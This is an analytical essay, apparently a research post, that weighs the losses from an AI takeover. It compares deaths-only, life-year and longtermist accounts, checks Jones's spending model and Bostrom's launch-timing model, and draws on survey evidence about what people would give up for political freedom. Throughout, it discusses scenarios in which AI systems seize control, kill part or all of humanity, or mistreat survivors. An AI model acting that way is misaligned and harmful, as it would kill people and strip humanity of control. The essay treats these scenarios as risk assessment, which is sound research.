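The figure of one half is illustrative, but it is consistent with Greenblatt's forecast, in which 25% of takeovers cause extinction and an average of 35% of people die in the rest. Under that forecast, the share of all takeovers that kill 5 billion or more people could be anywhere from a quarter to about two thirds.

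Another simplification has the opposite effect. Shulman and Thornley assume that 5/9 of people die in every global catastrophe, although extinction would kill everyone. If half of all AI existential catastrophes killed everybody and the other half killed nobody, a person's chance of dying in one this century would be 5% (half of 10%). Shulman and Thornley's figures imply 5.6% (5/9 of 10%), so the two simplifications would almost cancel out. Greenblatt's death share of about 51% is also close to 5/9. Their estimate of the danger to Americans may therefore be about right, though they can't call it a minimum.

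They also left out some pandemic risk. Their 3% covers only pandemics that cause an existential catastrophe, but a pandemic could kill 5 billion people without causing one. If half of the AI risk were removed, the pandemic figure would have to rise to about 8% to keep the total at 17%. That seems too high, because they cite a forecast that gives only a 7.6% chance of an engineered pathogen reducing the world's population by at least a tenth before 2100.

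None of this directly changes the $646 billion benefit, which depends on the 0.1-point cut and doesn't use the 17%. The starting risk matters only if it makes the cut harder to achieve. At 1.85% per decade, the package has to eliminate about 5.4% of the risk, and at 1.32%, about 7.6%. If it eliminated only 5.4% of the lower risk, the cut would be about 0.072 points and the benefit about $460 billion. The package breaks even at 0.062 points, so it would still pass even in the low case.

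AI safety and governance also make up only a small part of Shulman and Thornley's itemised costs, at most $10 billion of $319.6 billion. Nearly all the rest would pay for defences against pandemics. At their low prices, the AI spending would pay for itself if it reduced the risk of a catastrophe that kills 5 billion people by about 0.0016 percentage points, or one chance in 65,000. If half of the AI catastrophes it prevented would have killed nobody, it would have to prevent twice as many, which is still a small reduction in risk for $10 billion. The case for the AI spending is therefore fairly safe, even though the method assigns no value to preventing a bloodless takeover.

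### Paying for a future that other people will have

Government cost-benefit analysis can count things other than deaths. Some people would pay to protect things that will never affect them, such as wilderness they won't visit. Shulman and Thornley call this *altruistic willingness to pay*. They follow the legal scholars Eric Posner and Cass Sunstein, who argued in 2017 that people lose welfare when others violate their moral commitments, and that regulators should measure this loss by what people would pay to avoid it.

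US officials have already counted benefits that have no market price. When the Department of Justice wrote rules on access to public buildings, it considered what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to make the buildings accessible to those who do. It found that even a few pennies each would be enough to justify the rule. When it set standards for prisons, it also estimated what Americans would pay to prevent rape. In 1989 an appeals court rejected the Interior Department's way of measuring environmental damage because it left out the value people get from simply knowing that pristine places exist.

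One objection is that altruism can cancel itself out. If I care about my neighbour, I care about both the benefits she gets from a policy and the taxes she pays for it. Shulman and Thornley agree that this is a problem in general, but they think it doesn't apply to future generations, who won't have to pay for protections that people buy today. Another objection is that charities, rather than governments, should look after people's moral commitments. They answer that some people will contribute only if they know others will too, and a government can guarantee that.

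The main example is a refuge that would help a few survivors rebuild after a catastrophe. A refuge would save hardly anyone alive today, so it does badly in an ordinary value-of-a-statistical-life (VSL) calculation. But if Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 a year for refuges, the government could justify spending $1.65 billion a year on them.

The same reasoning could apply to a takeover that kills nobody. Suppose officials knew that AI systems would leave everyone alive and comfortable but permanently end human control. Preventing this would be worth nothing in a calculation based on deaths. But if citizens would each pay $5 a year to make it less likely, because they want their descendants to govern themselves, reducing the risk would be worth up to $1.65 billion a year. That is still a small amount. To match the $646 billion from the earlier calculation, each American would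 have to be willing to pay almost $200 a year for ten years.

Nobody seems to know how much people would actually pay, and the $5 is only an illustration. Shulman and Thornley cite a survey in which 23% of respondents judged human extinction uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. This rose to 50% when the researchers prompted respondents to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when the researchers asked them to suppose that future life would be much better than life today. The results suggest that people can quite easily come to care about the distant future. But the survey was about extinction, not life under AI rule, and respondents could call an outcome bad without having to pay anything to prevent it.

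Even a perfect survey would measure only how much people alive today care about the future. If the potential future population turned out to be a trillion times larger, a longtermist's estimate of the loss would grow enormously, but altruistic willingness to pay might not change at all.

### How much to spend on AI risk alone

The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, uses the same kind of prices to ask how much spending would be best. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's US GDP per person (about $85,000). For comparison, he notes that the United States gave up roughly 4% of GDP in response to COVID-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%, though he doubts this was the ideal amount.

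In his model, a typical person spends part of their income on reducing AI risk for ten years. At the end of the decade, AI either causes extinction or does nothing terrible, so there is no outcome in which people survive but lose control. The extinction risk depends on how much people have spent:

risk = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀ × (1 − ξ)ᴳ

Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of that risk that spending could eliminate, *G* is total spending in years of GDP, and ξ is the fraction of the avoidable risk that spending a full year's GDP would remove. Jones's baseline sets δ₀ at 1% and both φ and ξ at one half. The person then chooses the spending that best balances lower consumption now against a better chance of living out the rest of their life.

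In Jones's model, the best amount to spend on reducing the risk is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which lowers it from 1% to 0.67%. If the initial risk is half as large, the best amount falls to 8.3%. The same would happen if half of the 1% turned out to be a risk of losing control without any deaths. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, including initial risks from 0 to 2%. The best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about two thirds of the runs and zero in almost all the others, typically because the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it.

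These figures appear to be too high. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years adds up to almost 1.6 years of GDP, or about $134,000 per person. In return, the risk falls by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 per person at $10 million a life. The cost is therefore about four times the benefit.

The cause seems to be a mismatch of units. The model measures spending as a share of ten years' income but values a life in multiples of one year's consumption, which makes safety look ten times cheaper than it is. With the same unit for both, the best amount to spend in the baseline is zero. Under his other assumptions, spending becomes worthwhile only if the extinction risk over the decade exceeds about 2.4%. The same mismatch would also inflate the simulation results.

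Jones chose 1% as a conservative figure, and a higher risk could still support his conclusion. He cites AI researchers' median estimates of 5% or 10%, but those come from survey questions that combine extinction with severe disempowerment, and most of the questions set no ten-year limit. If half of a 5% risk were a risk of extinction, the extinction risk would barely exceed the threshold. The distinction between dying and losing control could therefore determine whether spending on Jones's scale is worthwhile, though it makes little difference to the case for Shulman and Thornley's $10 billion.

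In January 2026 Jones was still recommending at least 1% of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year, according to an article by Dave Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school. He also made a weaker claim, which doesn't depend on his model, that the right number is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". His baseline implies that the first $10 billion would lower the extinction risk by only about 0.0001 points, while Shulman and Thornley's AI spending would have to lower it by 0.0016 points to break even. The first few billion dollars could easily do more than a formula calibrated to a whole year's GDP suggests, because the cheapest and most useful work usually comes first. But neither paper offers evidence of how much the money would reduce the risk.

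In his baseline, Jones places no value on future generations. In a variation, he adds one generation as large as today's population and values each member's life at twice the remaining life of an average American, which sets the future weight, *N*, at about 2. The best amount to spend then rises from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP. With the units corrected, it would rise from nothing to a few percent.

Even an *N* of 2, which longtermists would consider absurdly small, changes how bad a bloodless takeover looks. If extinction destroys 1 unit of value for the living and 2 for the next generation, a takeover that leaves the living unharmed but makes the next generation's lives worthless destroys 2 of the 3 units. Its loss weight is then about 0.67, compared with 0 if only deaths are counted.

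## Counting the expected life-years of people alive today

Someone who cares only about people alive today can count expected years of life instead of deaths. This changes the calculation a great deal, because a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) might cure ageing if it were aligned with what people want. The calculation would then include the centuries of life that people alive today could gain, as well as the decades they could lose.

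Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) works out what follows from this. His earlier papers helped found longtermism, but here he takes a person-affecting view, which he doesn't endorse overall. In a preface to the LessWrong copy, he warns that other important factors would affect which timing is best all things considered. When readers objected, he replied that a person-affecting view might be one component of a more plausible ethics, so its implications were worth working out.

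About 170,000 people die every day, so refusing to build superintelligence would not keep anyone alive for very long. Bostrom therefore compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, rather than to Russian roulette.

### Forty years or fourteen hundred

Global life expectancy at birth is about 73 and the median person is a little over 30, so Bostrom assumes the average person would live 40 more years without superintelligence. With aligned superintelligence, he supposes medicine could keep everyone's annual risk of death at about 0.07%, the same as a healthy 20-year-old's in a rich country. At that rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average (1 ÷ 0.0007).

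If launching a superintelligence now has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when:

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, so *x* < 1 − 40 ÷ 1,400 ≈ 97%

The 97% is a break-even point. At a 96% risk, people would live 56 more years on average instead of 40, although nearly all of that average would come from a 4% chance of a very long life.

The limit depends on how much people would gain from superintelligence. If it raised remaining life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, for example because ageing turned out to be very hard to cure, the limit would be 33%. If those 60 years were also twice as good as years are now, it would be 67%. Better ordinary medicine would lower the limit, because people would have more to lose. If medicine alone raised remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 200, the 97% limit would fall to 86%. Several LessWrong commenters complained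 that the paper gives no probability for such progress. Bostrom agreed that advances in longevity medicine would be a reason to wait longer for superintelligence.

### When to launch

People could also delay the launch while researchers make AI safer. Bostrom assumes that the risk of a fatal launch starts at *p*₀ and falls by a constant percentage each year, which corresponds to a continuous rate *r*. Here *m*₀ is the yearly death rate now (1/40, or 2.5%), and *m*₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400).

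Suppose the risk has fallen to *P*. Waiting one more year has three effects:

- It lowers the risk by about *r* × *P*.
- It adds a chance of *m*₀ × (1 − *P*) that a person dies during the year and misses a launch that would have succeeded.
- It gives that person one more ordinary year, which is worth 1/1,400 of the prize, or *m*₁.

Waiting is worthwhile as long as *rP* + *m*₁ is greater than *m*₀(1 − *P*). The best moment to launch is therefore when the risk has fallen to (*m*₀ − *m*₁) ÷ (*m*₀ + *r*), which happens after:

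*t** = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) ÷ (*m*₀ − *m*₁)] years

If the result is negative, the best time to launch is now. One commenter worried that people who redid the calculation every year would put off the launch forever. That wouldn't happen in this model, because the rule depends only on how low the risk has fallen, so repeating the calculation a year later would give the same date.

If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best delay is 9.4 years, by which time the risk is about 19%. Launching immediately would give people 700 years on average. Waiting would give them about 910, even though a fifth of them would die before the launch.

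| Starting risk | Yearly fall in risk | Best delay | Risk at launch | Best delay with 3% discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 19% | 2.6 years |
| 50% | 1% | none | 50% | 29 years |
| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 19% | 11.3 years |
| 50% | 50% | 3.9 years | 3% | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 1% | 14.3 years | 69% | 76 years |
| 95% | 10% | 15.5 years | 19% | 17.4 years |

Very fast and very slow safety progress both favour an early launch. If progress is fast, the risk soon becomes low enough. If it is slow, people die while waiting and get little in return. (For a 95% risk that falls by 1% a year, the LessWrong copy gives a delay of 14.3 years, but the formula gives 31.4.)

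Discounting matters more than any other adjustment. At a rate of 3% a year, the 40 years people can expect to live now have a present value of about 18 years, and the 1,400 they could expect after a successful launch have a present value of about 33. The gain from success is therefore much smaller, since the longer life expectancy is worth less than twice the shorter one, compared with 35 times without discounting. If the only options are to launch now or never, the highest acceptable risk falls from 97% to 44%. In the formula for the best launch date, discounting adds 0.03 to *m*₀ + *r*, which lengthens the delay.

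If life after a successful launch were also twice as good, the limit would go back up to 72%. Bostrom models risk aversion by raising total discounted life to the power 0.74, so that each extra year adds less value than the one before. This lowers the limit to 61%.

He takes the 0.74 from studies in health economics. Ignoring discounting, a person with this value would accept a coin flip between instant death and just over two and a half times their remaining life. Many people would surely refuse. The studies also can't have observed real choices about gambling for 1,400 years of life, so the right figure for this gamble could be quite different.

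In his more elaborate models, Bostrom assumes that safety work goes fastest just after a superintelligent system becomes available, because researchers can then study the system itself. The best plan is often to develop it quickly and pause before deploying it, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one scenario, where the system is ready now and the starting risk is 50%, the best pause is 1.3 years, which reduces the risk to about 26%. He lists many ways a pause could backfire and says the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

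### What happens to survivors

All these limits assume that a failed launch kills everyone. In a footnote, Bostrom says one could instead interpret the probability of doom as the expected fraction of people who die. He also says the tolerable probability of *misaligned* superintelligence could be higher than 97%, "plausibly as high as 100%", since it might well leave people alive. He cites Greenblatt, who expects a takeover to kill about half of all people on average.

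The 97% limit assumes that everyone who avoids death gets 1,400 years of life. That is reasonable after a successful launch, but AI systems that have seized power may not cure human diseases. So a certain takeover that kills half of humanity isn't necessarily acceptable, even though the expected fraction killed, 50%, is far below 97%.

It is better to give survivors their own life expectancy. Let *p* be the probability that the launch leads to a takeover, *D* the death share, and *S* the average number of years that survivors go on to live. Launching raises life expectancy if:

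(1 − *p*) × 1,400 + *p* × (1 − *D*) × *S* > 40

Solving for *p* gives:

*p* < 1,360 ÷ (1,400 − (1 − *D*) × *S*)

With *D* at 0.5 and *S* at 40, the limit is 1,360 ÷ 1,380, or about 98.6%. It reaches 100% only if survivors live at least 80 more years on average, because the surviving half must make up for the years the other half lose.

| Death share (*D*) | Limit if *S* = 20 | Limit if *S* = 40 | Limit if *S* = 80 | *S* needed for a limit of 100% |
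|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.6% | 100% | 100% | 40 years |
| 0.5 | 97.8% | 98.6% | 100% | 80 years |
| 0.89 (Levin's estimate) | 97.3% | 97.4% | 97.8% | 364 years |
| 1 | 97.1% | 97.1% | 97.1% | impossible |

Bostrom's 100% may still be right on his assumptions, since *S* is an average. Suppose the AIs would either leave survivors with the ordinary 40 more years of expected life or give them the full 1,400. A 3% chance of the latter would be enough to raise *S* to 80. AIs willing to spend a tiny share of their resources on keeping humans alive might also share some medicine. With Levin's death share, however, the chance would have to be about 24%, which is a lot to expect from AIs that had just killed most of humanity.

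Survival barely changes the limit in the basic model because 40 years are so few compared with 1,400. It matters much more when the prize is smaller:

| Value of a successful launch | Limit if takeover kills everyone | Limit if half survive with today's life expectancy |
|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97.1% | 98.6% |
| 1,400 years, discounted at 3% | 44% | 61% |
| 60 years | 33% | 50% |

With a 3% discount rate, the limit can't reach 100% if half of the people die and life gets no better. The survivors' lives would have to be worth twice today's 18 discounted years, or about 36, but even living forever is worth only about 33. Bostrom's remark about 100% is therefore true in his simplest model but not when he extends it to include discounting.

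The best launch date also depends on how many people would survive a takeover and how long they would live. In the earlier example, where the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best delay is 9.4 years if takeover kills everyone. It falls only to 9.2 years if half survive with ordinary lifespans, but to 2.8 years if ageing is also cured under AI rule and those survivors get 1,400 years of life each.

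So far, these calculations count only how long survivors live. To include survivor harm, *h*, one can multiply *S* by (1 − *h*). If AI rule halved the value of survivors' remaining years, they would each need 160 years, rather than 80, for the limit to reach 100% when *D* is 0.5.

Some lives might be worse than death, which would make *h* greater than 1. Several commenters objected that Bostrom's model gives only positive weights to the quality of life. One thought that nearly getting alignment right would typically leave large numbers of people in inescapable servitude. If half of all people survived for 1,400 years in lives as bad as the aligned ones would be good, the highest acceptable probability of takeover would be about 65%. Cheap medicine, which helped the case for launching, would then weaken it considerably by prolonging these lives.

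### Compared with what?

Even counting only people alive today, the estimated loss from a takeover depends heavily on what it is compared with. If a takeover kills nobody and people live another 40 years, they lose no expected life-years compared with their prospects today, but they lose 1,360 of the 1,400 years (97%) they could expect with an aligned superintelligence.

| Outcome | Average years left | Share lost, compared with today's prospects | Share lost, compared with the aligned future |
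|---|---|---|---|
| No superintelligence | 40 | 0 | 0.97 |
| Takeover, nobody dies, ordinary lifespans | 40 | 0 | 0.97 |
| Takeover, half die, ordinary lifespans | 20 | 0.5 | 0.99 |
| Takeover, nobody dies, ageing cured | 1,400 | none (a large gain) | 0 |
| Extinction | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Survivable loss of control can be nearly as bad as extinction when compared with a future with aligned AI, even if no future person counts. Longtermists reach a similar result because they think survivors lose the chance to settle other galaxies. In this account, survivors lose a cure for ageing. If their AI rulers gave them the cure, the loss would disappear, because the account gives no value to control itself.

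The right comparison depends on what would happen without a takeover. Someone deciding whether to ban superintelligence should compare a takeover with today's prospects, because people would have roughly those prospects under a ban. An engineer who assumes that somebody will build superintelligence and is working to align it should compare a takeover with an aligned future. Turning a bloodless takeover into an aligned future would give each person 1,360 more years, compared with 40 from turning an extinction into a bloodless takeover. On these numbers, the engineer should care far more about alignment than about making takeovers less deadly.

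Changing the benchmark changes how large a loss looks, but not which option gives people the most expected years. People often quote the size of a loss by itself, though, and the same future under AI rule can be described as one where people alive today lose nothing or one where they lose 97% of everything.

The gap between the yardsticks also depends on whether a very long life is worth proportionally more than an ordinary one. Bostrom considers what he calls the "full cup" view, on which dying before about seventy is bad but living far beyond it adds little. On this view, survivors with ordinary lifespans would have lost hardly anything, even compared with the aligned future, unless that future also made life much better. Bostrom rejects the view, arguing that extra years seem unattractive in old age mainly because of illness, loneliness and decline, which superintelligence might cure.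 He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. This is decent evidence that old people value their lives, but it doesn't show whether someone's thirteenth century of life would be as good as their first.

### Would people accept the gamble?

Drawing on the footnote about the expected fraction killed, a LessWrong commenter described an alternative in which 97% of people are killed now so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. In the simple model, this is worth the same as a gamble with a 97% chance that everyone dies and a 3% chance that everyone gets the long life. Most people would find the alternative monstrous, but the commenter argued that anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should prefer it to the gamble, because the surviving 3% could have descendants.

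Bostrom replied that he meant to show only that launching at a 97% risk would raise life expectancy on the stated assumptions, not that such a risk is "acceptable". He added that killing a random part of the population may be morally different from letting technology advance, even if the expected outcomes are the same. The offer would also leave people with radically unequal lives, whereas in the original gamble everyone shares the same fate.

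These are good reasons to treat the two cases differently, but the survivor condition treats them the same because it uses only the average death share.

People also have different amounts to gain. A person with 10 years left would break even at a 99.3% risk of universal death, and a person with 60 years left at 95.7%. Bostrom concludes that people who are old, sick or poor should generally want an earlier launch, and that a policy that gives extra weight to the worst off should bring the launch forward.

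Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, objected on LessWrong that the model combines a person-affecting view with a very thin idea of what is good for people. He said that ordinary people want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end, and that they may also want to live in a world they understand.

Bostrom's answer on children was that grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, but young people may want an earlier one for their grandparents' sake, so the two could roughly cancel out. He also suggested that AI could help people who want to understand the world by explaining it better than anyone does now. He accepted that a wish for the world not to end belongs in the separate analysis of existential risk that he had set aside.

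The reply about families works reasonably well for people already alive, but it doesn't apply to the wish that humanity continue or that one's descendants govern themselves, because no opposite wish cancels these. People alive today have these wishes, so a person-affecting view that counts preferences as well as years should include them, much as cost-benefit analysis can include altruistic willingness to pay.

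Even a modest preference of this kind can delay the best launch date considerably. Another commenter modified the model so that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations. If they use all of that 10% to wait, the best delay in the earlier example grows from 9.4 years to about 19.6, and the risk at launch falls from 19% to about 6%. In this model, people don't have to be longtermists to justify much more caution.

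Commenters also argued about whether societies make decisions by counting only the living. One critic pointed out that governments plan for climate change and nuclear waste over periods longer than most of their citizens will live. He was confident that almost any politician would call universal infertility a catastrophe, even if everyone alive went on to have a happy life. He also thought that if earlier generations had applied the model's reasoning, they would have gambled everything on tiny chances of immortality, and humanity might well have died out.

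Bostrom answered that governments don't consistently follow any moral theory. But he thought "benefit currently existing citizens" describes them better than a neutral concern for everyone who might ever live. Governments spend much more on amenities for the present population than on nuclear waste, and they leave large debts to their successors.

Both of them are probably right. Caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether there are any, and the infertility example shows the difference well. Like a bloodless takeover, infertility need not shorten any existing life, yet hardly anyone would call it harmless. Bostrom's reply does not suggest otherwise.

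The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström is angrier in *Full speed ahead!*, where he calls Bostrom's statement that he is only adopting a perspective "a kind of deniability clause". He thinks it lets Bostrom make a bold case for speed and then, when challenged, retreat to a harmless claim about arithmetic. Kulveit expected others to use the paper this way, and Bostrom conceded that this was plausible. The complaint has some force, since the paper's conclusion calls surgery the "appropriate analogy" without adding "if only the living count". But Bostrom states his perspective clearly near the beginning, and philosophers often work out the consequences of views they don't hold.

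Häggström also doubts that people want what the model assumes they want. He thinks the average person would find it absurd to be asked what risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept in return for living to 1,000, and wouldn't accept even 1%. This is a guess without survey evidence. If he is right, a planner who launched at the calculated optimum would be overruling nearly everyone for their own good.

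His main demand is for consent. He says requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, but it would be reasonable to require a solid majority of the world's population to agree first. He finds it shocking that Bostrom doesn't mention this. Kulveit had made a similar point about the surgery analogy, and Bostrom replied that a patient makes the final decision but can still use an analysis of the risks. That is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but a heart patient can refuse an operation, while nobody could opt out of a superintelligence that other people had launched.

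## One forecast under each account, and when deaths dominate

Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI systems will take over. This number is illustrative, and someone who prefers 5% can halve every result. Greenblatt estimates that a takeover has a 25% chance of causing extinction, and that 35% of people die in the other cases. The expected share of people who die in a takeover is therefore 0.5125 before rounding. Out of 1,000 possible futures, 900 have no takeover, 25 end with everyone dead, and 75 leave survivors under AI rule.

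The accounts differ only in how much they count as lost in each ending:

| Account | Loss in extinction | Loss if some survive | Loss given takeover | Expected loss (× 10%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths only | 1 | 0.35 | 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.35 = 0.5125 | 5.1% |
| Life-years, compared with today's prospects | 1 | 0.35 | 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.35 = 0.5125 | 5.1% |
| Life-years, compared with an aligned future | 1 | 1 − 0.65 × 40 ÷ 1,400 = 0.981 | 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.981 = 0.986 | 9.9% |
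| Longtermist, with *w* = 0.99 for survivable outcomes | 1 | 0.99 | 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.99 = 0.9925 | 9.9% |

Counting life-years gives the same expected loss as counting deaths if the baseline is today's remaining life expectancy, because survivors who live another 40 years have lost nothing. If the baseline is the 1,400 years that Bostrom supposes people could expect with an aligned superintelligence, survivors also lose nearly all of those years, so the expected loss almost doubles. The longtermist row assumes that 1% of the future's value remains whenever anyone survives. Lowering that to a billionth would only raise the expected loss from 9.9% to 10%.

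The two 9.9% figures match because both accounts treat a takeover as an almost total loss, so the expected loss is almost equal to the probability of takeover, but they are shares of very different totals. The 9.9% in the third row is about 1.1 trillion years of life. The longtermist 9.9% is a share of all future generations, which could be far larger. With eight billion people alive, the deaths-only figure comes to about 410 million expected deaths, or 16 billion years of ordinary life.

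The longtermist total also depends on the weight given to survivable outcomes. It is 2.5% at *w* = 0, 6.25% at *w* = 0.5 and 10% at *w* = 1. Below *w* = 0.35 it is lower than the deaths-only figure, although the longtermist account usually makes takeovers look worse. This is because future generations dominate the total, so the deaths of a third of the people alive today add almost nothing to it unless they also change what comes later.

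The 2.5% figure makes sense mainly for someone who thinks a small surviving civilisation would already achieve nearly all possible value. If the weight were 0 because the AIs made excellent use of the galaxies, extinction wouldn't lose everything either.

### If extinction is much more likely

Many people think Greenblatt is too optimistic about survival. If the probability of extinction given takeover rises from 25% to 90%, with everything else unchanged, the death share becomes 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.35 = 0.935.

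| Account | Expected loss at *e* = 0.25 | Expected loss at *e* = 0.9 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths only | 5.1% | 9.35% | 82% |
| Life-years, compared with an aligned future | 9.86% | 9.98% | 1.2% |
| Longtermist, *w* = 1 | 10% | 10% | none |
| Longtermist, *w* = 0.99 | 9.93% | 9.99% | 0.7% |
| Longtermist, *w* = 0.5 | 6.25% | 9.5% | 52% |
| Longtermist, *w* = 0 | 2.5% | 9% | 260% |

The change adds almost 340 million expected deaths, but for a longtermist with *w* = 0.99, its effect on expected loss is smaller than the error in any realistic estimate of *p*. This is because turning a survivable takeover into an extinction adds 1 − *d*, or 0.65, to the deaths-only loss but only 1 − *w*, or 0.01, to the longtermist loss.

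The last row reverses the usual contrast. A longtermist who gives survivable outcomes no weight should care more about the chance of extinction, in proportion to the total, than someone who counts only the living. Longtermists can therefore ignore whether people survive only if they also think survivors would keep very little of what matters.

If *d*, the share of people who die in outcomes short of extinction, doubles from 35% to 70%, the deaths-only figure rises by about half, to 7.75%, while the longtermist figure doesn't change.

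### When deaths are most of the loss

Counting only deaths treats life under AI rule as no worse than life today. To drop that assumption, add survivor harm, *h*, for everyone who lives:

loss given takeover = *D* + (1 − *D*) × *h*

Deaths make up more than half of this total when *D* is greater than (1 − *D*) × *h*, or in other words when:

*h* < *D* ÷ (1 − *D*)

| Death share (*D*) | Deaths are the larger part if *h* is below |
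|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.05 | 0.053 |
| 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 0.35 | 0.54 |
| 0.5125 (Greenblatt's estimates) | 1.05 |
| 0.89 (Levin's estimate) | 8.1 |

With Greenblatt's estimates, deaths account for most of the expected loss at every *h* up to 1. Even at *h* = 1, where survivors' lives are worth nothing to them, deaths make up 51% of the loss. A rough estimate for the present generation could therefore start with deaths without being wildly wrong. But survivor harm would still matter, since at *h* = 0.5 it raises the expected loss from 5.1% to 7.6%.

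If a takeover kills only 5% of people, survivor harm becomes the larger part of the loss once *h* exceeds about 0.053. For a person with 40 years left, that is equivalent to losing just over two years of life. Almost any tyranny would be worse than that, so an estimate of the loss from such a takeover should mostly concern how the survivors live.

Greenblatt's average includes the quarter of takeovers that leave no survivors to harm. In the rest, 35% of people die on average, and harm to survivors accounts for more of the loss than deaths do whenever *h* is above 0.54. Someone who became convinced that AI systems would never cause extinction should therefore pay more attention to survivors' lives, even if their other estimates stayed the same.

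The same formula applies to the comparison with an aligned future. Each survivor misses out on 1,360 of 1,400 years, so the loss per survivor, *h*, is 0.97 before accounting for how the AIs treat people. Deaths then make up about 52% of the loss.

### What survivors might go through

Nobody has a good estimate of *h*. In notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt describes several conditions in which people might survive, but not how good their lives would be. One commenter on the notes imagined an AI that gives humans only what it takes to keep them "alive and plausibly happy", in which case *h* could be quite low. But the commenter thought this very unlikely, and expected that an AI with some distorted concern for humans would more often fill the world with crude simulated people who praise it all day.

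Combining an estimate of *h* with Greenblatt's death share can count the same harm twice. *D* already includes people whom AIs rewire or upload against their will, so *h* should cover only what happens to everyone else.

Counting the loss to people whom AIs alter or upload as survivor harm, rather than as part of *D*, would leave the total loss unchanged but could change which part is larger. If these people were 5% of humanity, for example, literal deaths would be 46.25% of people, and deaths would be the larger part only if *h* for the remaining survivors were below about 0.85. The claim that deaths dominate for every *h* up to 1 therefore depends partly on what Greenblatt counts as a death.

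A small chance of something terrible could also matter more than the typical case. Suppose 95% of survivors lose a fifth of the value of their lives, while 5% suffer so badly that each loses ten times as much as they would have lost by dying. The average *h* is 0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 10 = 0.69, and the 5% account for 0.5 of it. Greenblatt mentions that an AI might mistreat people to carry out a threat against someone who cares about them. He considers such motives unlikely, and there is no evidence from which to estimate how many people they would affect.

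### What people would give up for political freedom

The evidence about losing political freedom under human governments is better. *Estimating the value of democracy relative to other institutional and economic outcomes* (Adserà, Arenas and Boix, 2023) surveyed about 2,000 people each in Brazil, France and the United States in 2021 and 2022. Respondents saw seven pairs of imaginary societies, chose one society from each pair and rated both from 0 to 10. The societies differed in whether they had free elections, in the income the respondent would have, and in four other features, such as public health insurance and inequality.

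Adserà and colleagues used the ratings to calculate how much extra income people would need before they considered a society without free elections just as good as one with them. They needed an extra 168% of the national average income in Brazil, 219% in the United States and 236% in France, so someone on the average income would need roughly three times as much money in total. People would give up public health insurance for much less in Brazil (65%) and the United States (54%), while the French wanted almost as much for it as for elections.

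These figures give a rough value of *h*. The American answer is about $158,000 a year. The US Department of Transportation's main value of a statistical life for 2021 is $11.8 million, or $295,000 for each of 40 remaining years. Living without free elections would then take away a little over half the value of each year, so *h* is about 0.54. If people discount later years at 3%, a fixed span of 40 years has a present value of about 23 years, so each year is worth about $510,000 and *h* falls to 0.31.

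This calculation is easy to overinterpret. The survey varied personal income only between 80% and 125% of the national average, so no respondent considered a tripled income. Adserà and colleagues measured the effect of small differences and extended it in a straight line. The value of a statistical life is also scaled up from small trade-offs, so the two numbers are at least similar in kind. But respondents gave up nothing by choosing a society on a screen, and the absence of elections is very hard to overlook in a list of six features.

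The average also hides disagreement. At least three quarters of respondents in each country gave democracy a positive weight, and most of the rest gave it a small negative one. For that minority, losing elections would add nothing to *h*.

*Do Ukrainians still prefer self-defense against Russia at any cost?* (Dill, Howlett and Müller-Crepon, 2026) reports a survey in wartime Ukraine that asked people to weigh political freedom against deaths. The 2,580 respondents chose between strategies for continuing the war, which varied in how many people would die, how likely Russia was to launch a nuclear strike, how much territory Ukraine would give up, and who would govern the country. In the harsher of two versions, up to 160,000 soldiers and 24,000 civilians would die within a year, and the risk of a nuclear strike was as high as 45%.

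About 77% of respondents rejected a Russian-controlled government whatever else the strategy involved. In the milder version 76% did so, compared with 79% in July 2022. Respondents also cared about deaths, and they cared much more about limiting the harm when two strategies led to the same political and territorial result.

Leaving aside the nuclear risk, a small *h* could explain this result. The largest possible difference in deaths between two strategies in the harsher version was 138,000, which is under 1% of Ukraine's population. A person who thought Russian rule would take away one hundredth of the value of everyone's life could reasonably prefer to fight. The nuclear risk adds an unknown number of expected deaths, since respondents weren't told how many people a strike would kill. Dill and colleagues didn't ask whether respondents would give the same answer if a tenth or half of the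 population were going to die.

Cold War pollsters asked about much larger numbers of deaths. During the Berlin crisis, according to Time, a British poll asked people whether they would rather be "Red than dead". In that poll, 31% chose communism, 21% chose nuclear war and 48% refused to answer. Time called the question loaded. *Better Dead Than Red*, an online exhibit on civil defence, cites an unnamed poll from 1961 in which 82% of Americans preferred nuclear war to communism.

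The value of *h* implied by such an answer depends on how likely people thought they were to die in the war. If they cared only about their own lives, choosing war makes sense when *h* under communism is greater than their chance of dying, and *h* would have to be higher still if they expected life after a nuclear war to be miserable. In Britain, 3% of people thought they had a good chance of surviving a nuclear war. Gallup asked Americans a similar question several months after the Cuban missile crisis, and 52% called their chances poor while 37% said "just 50-50".

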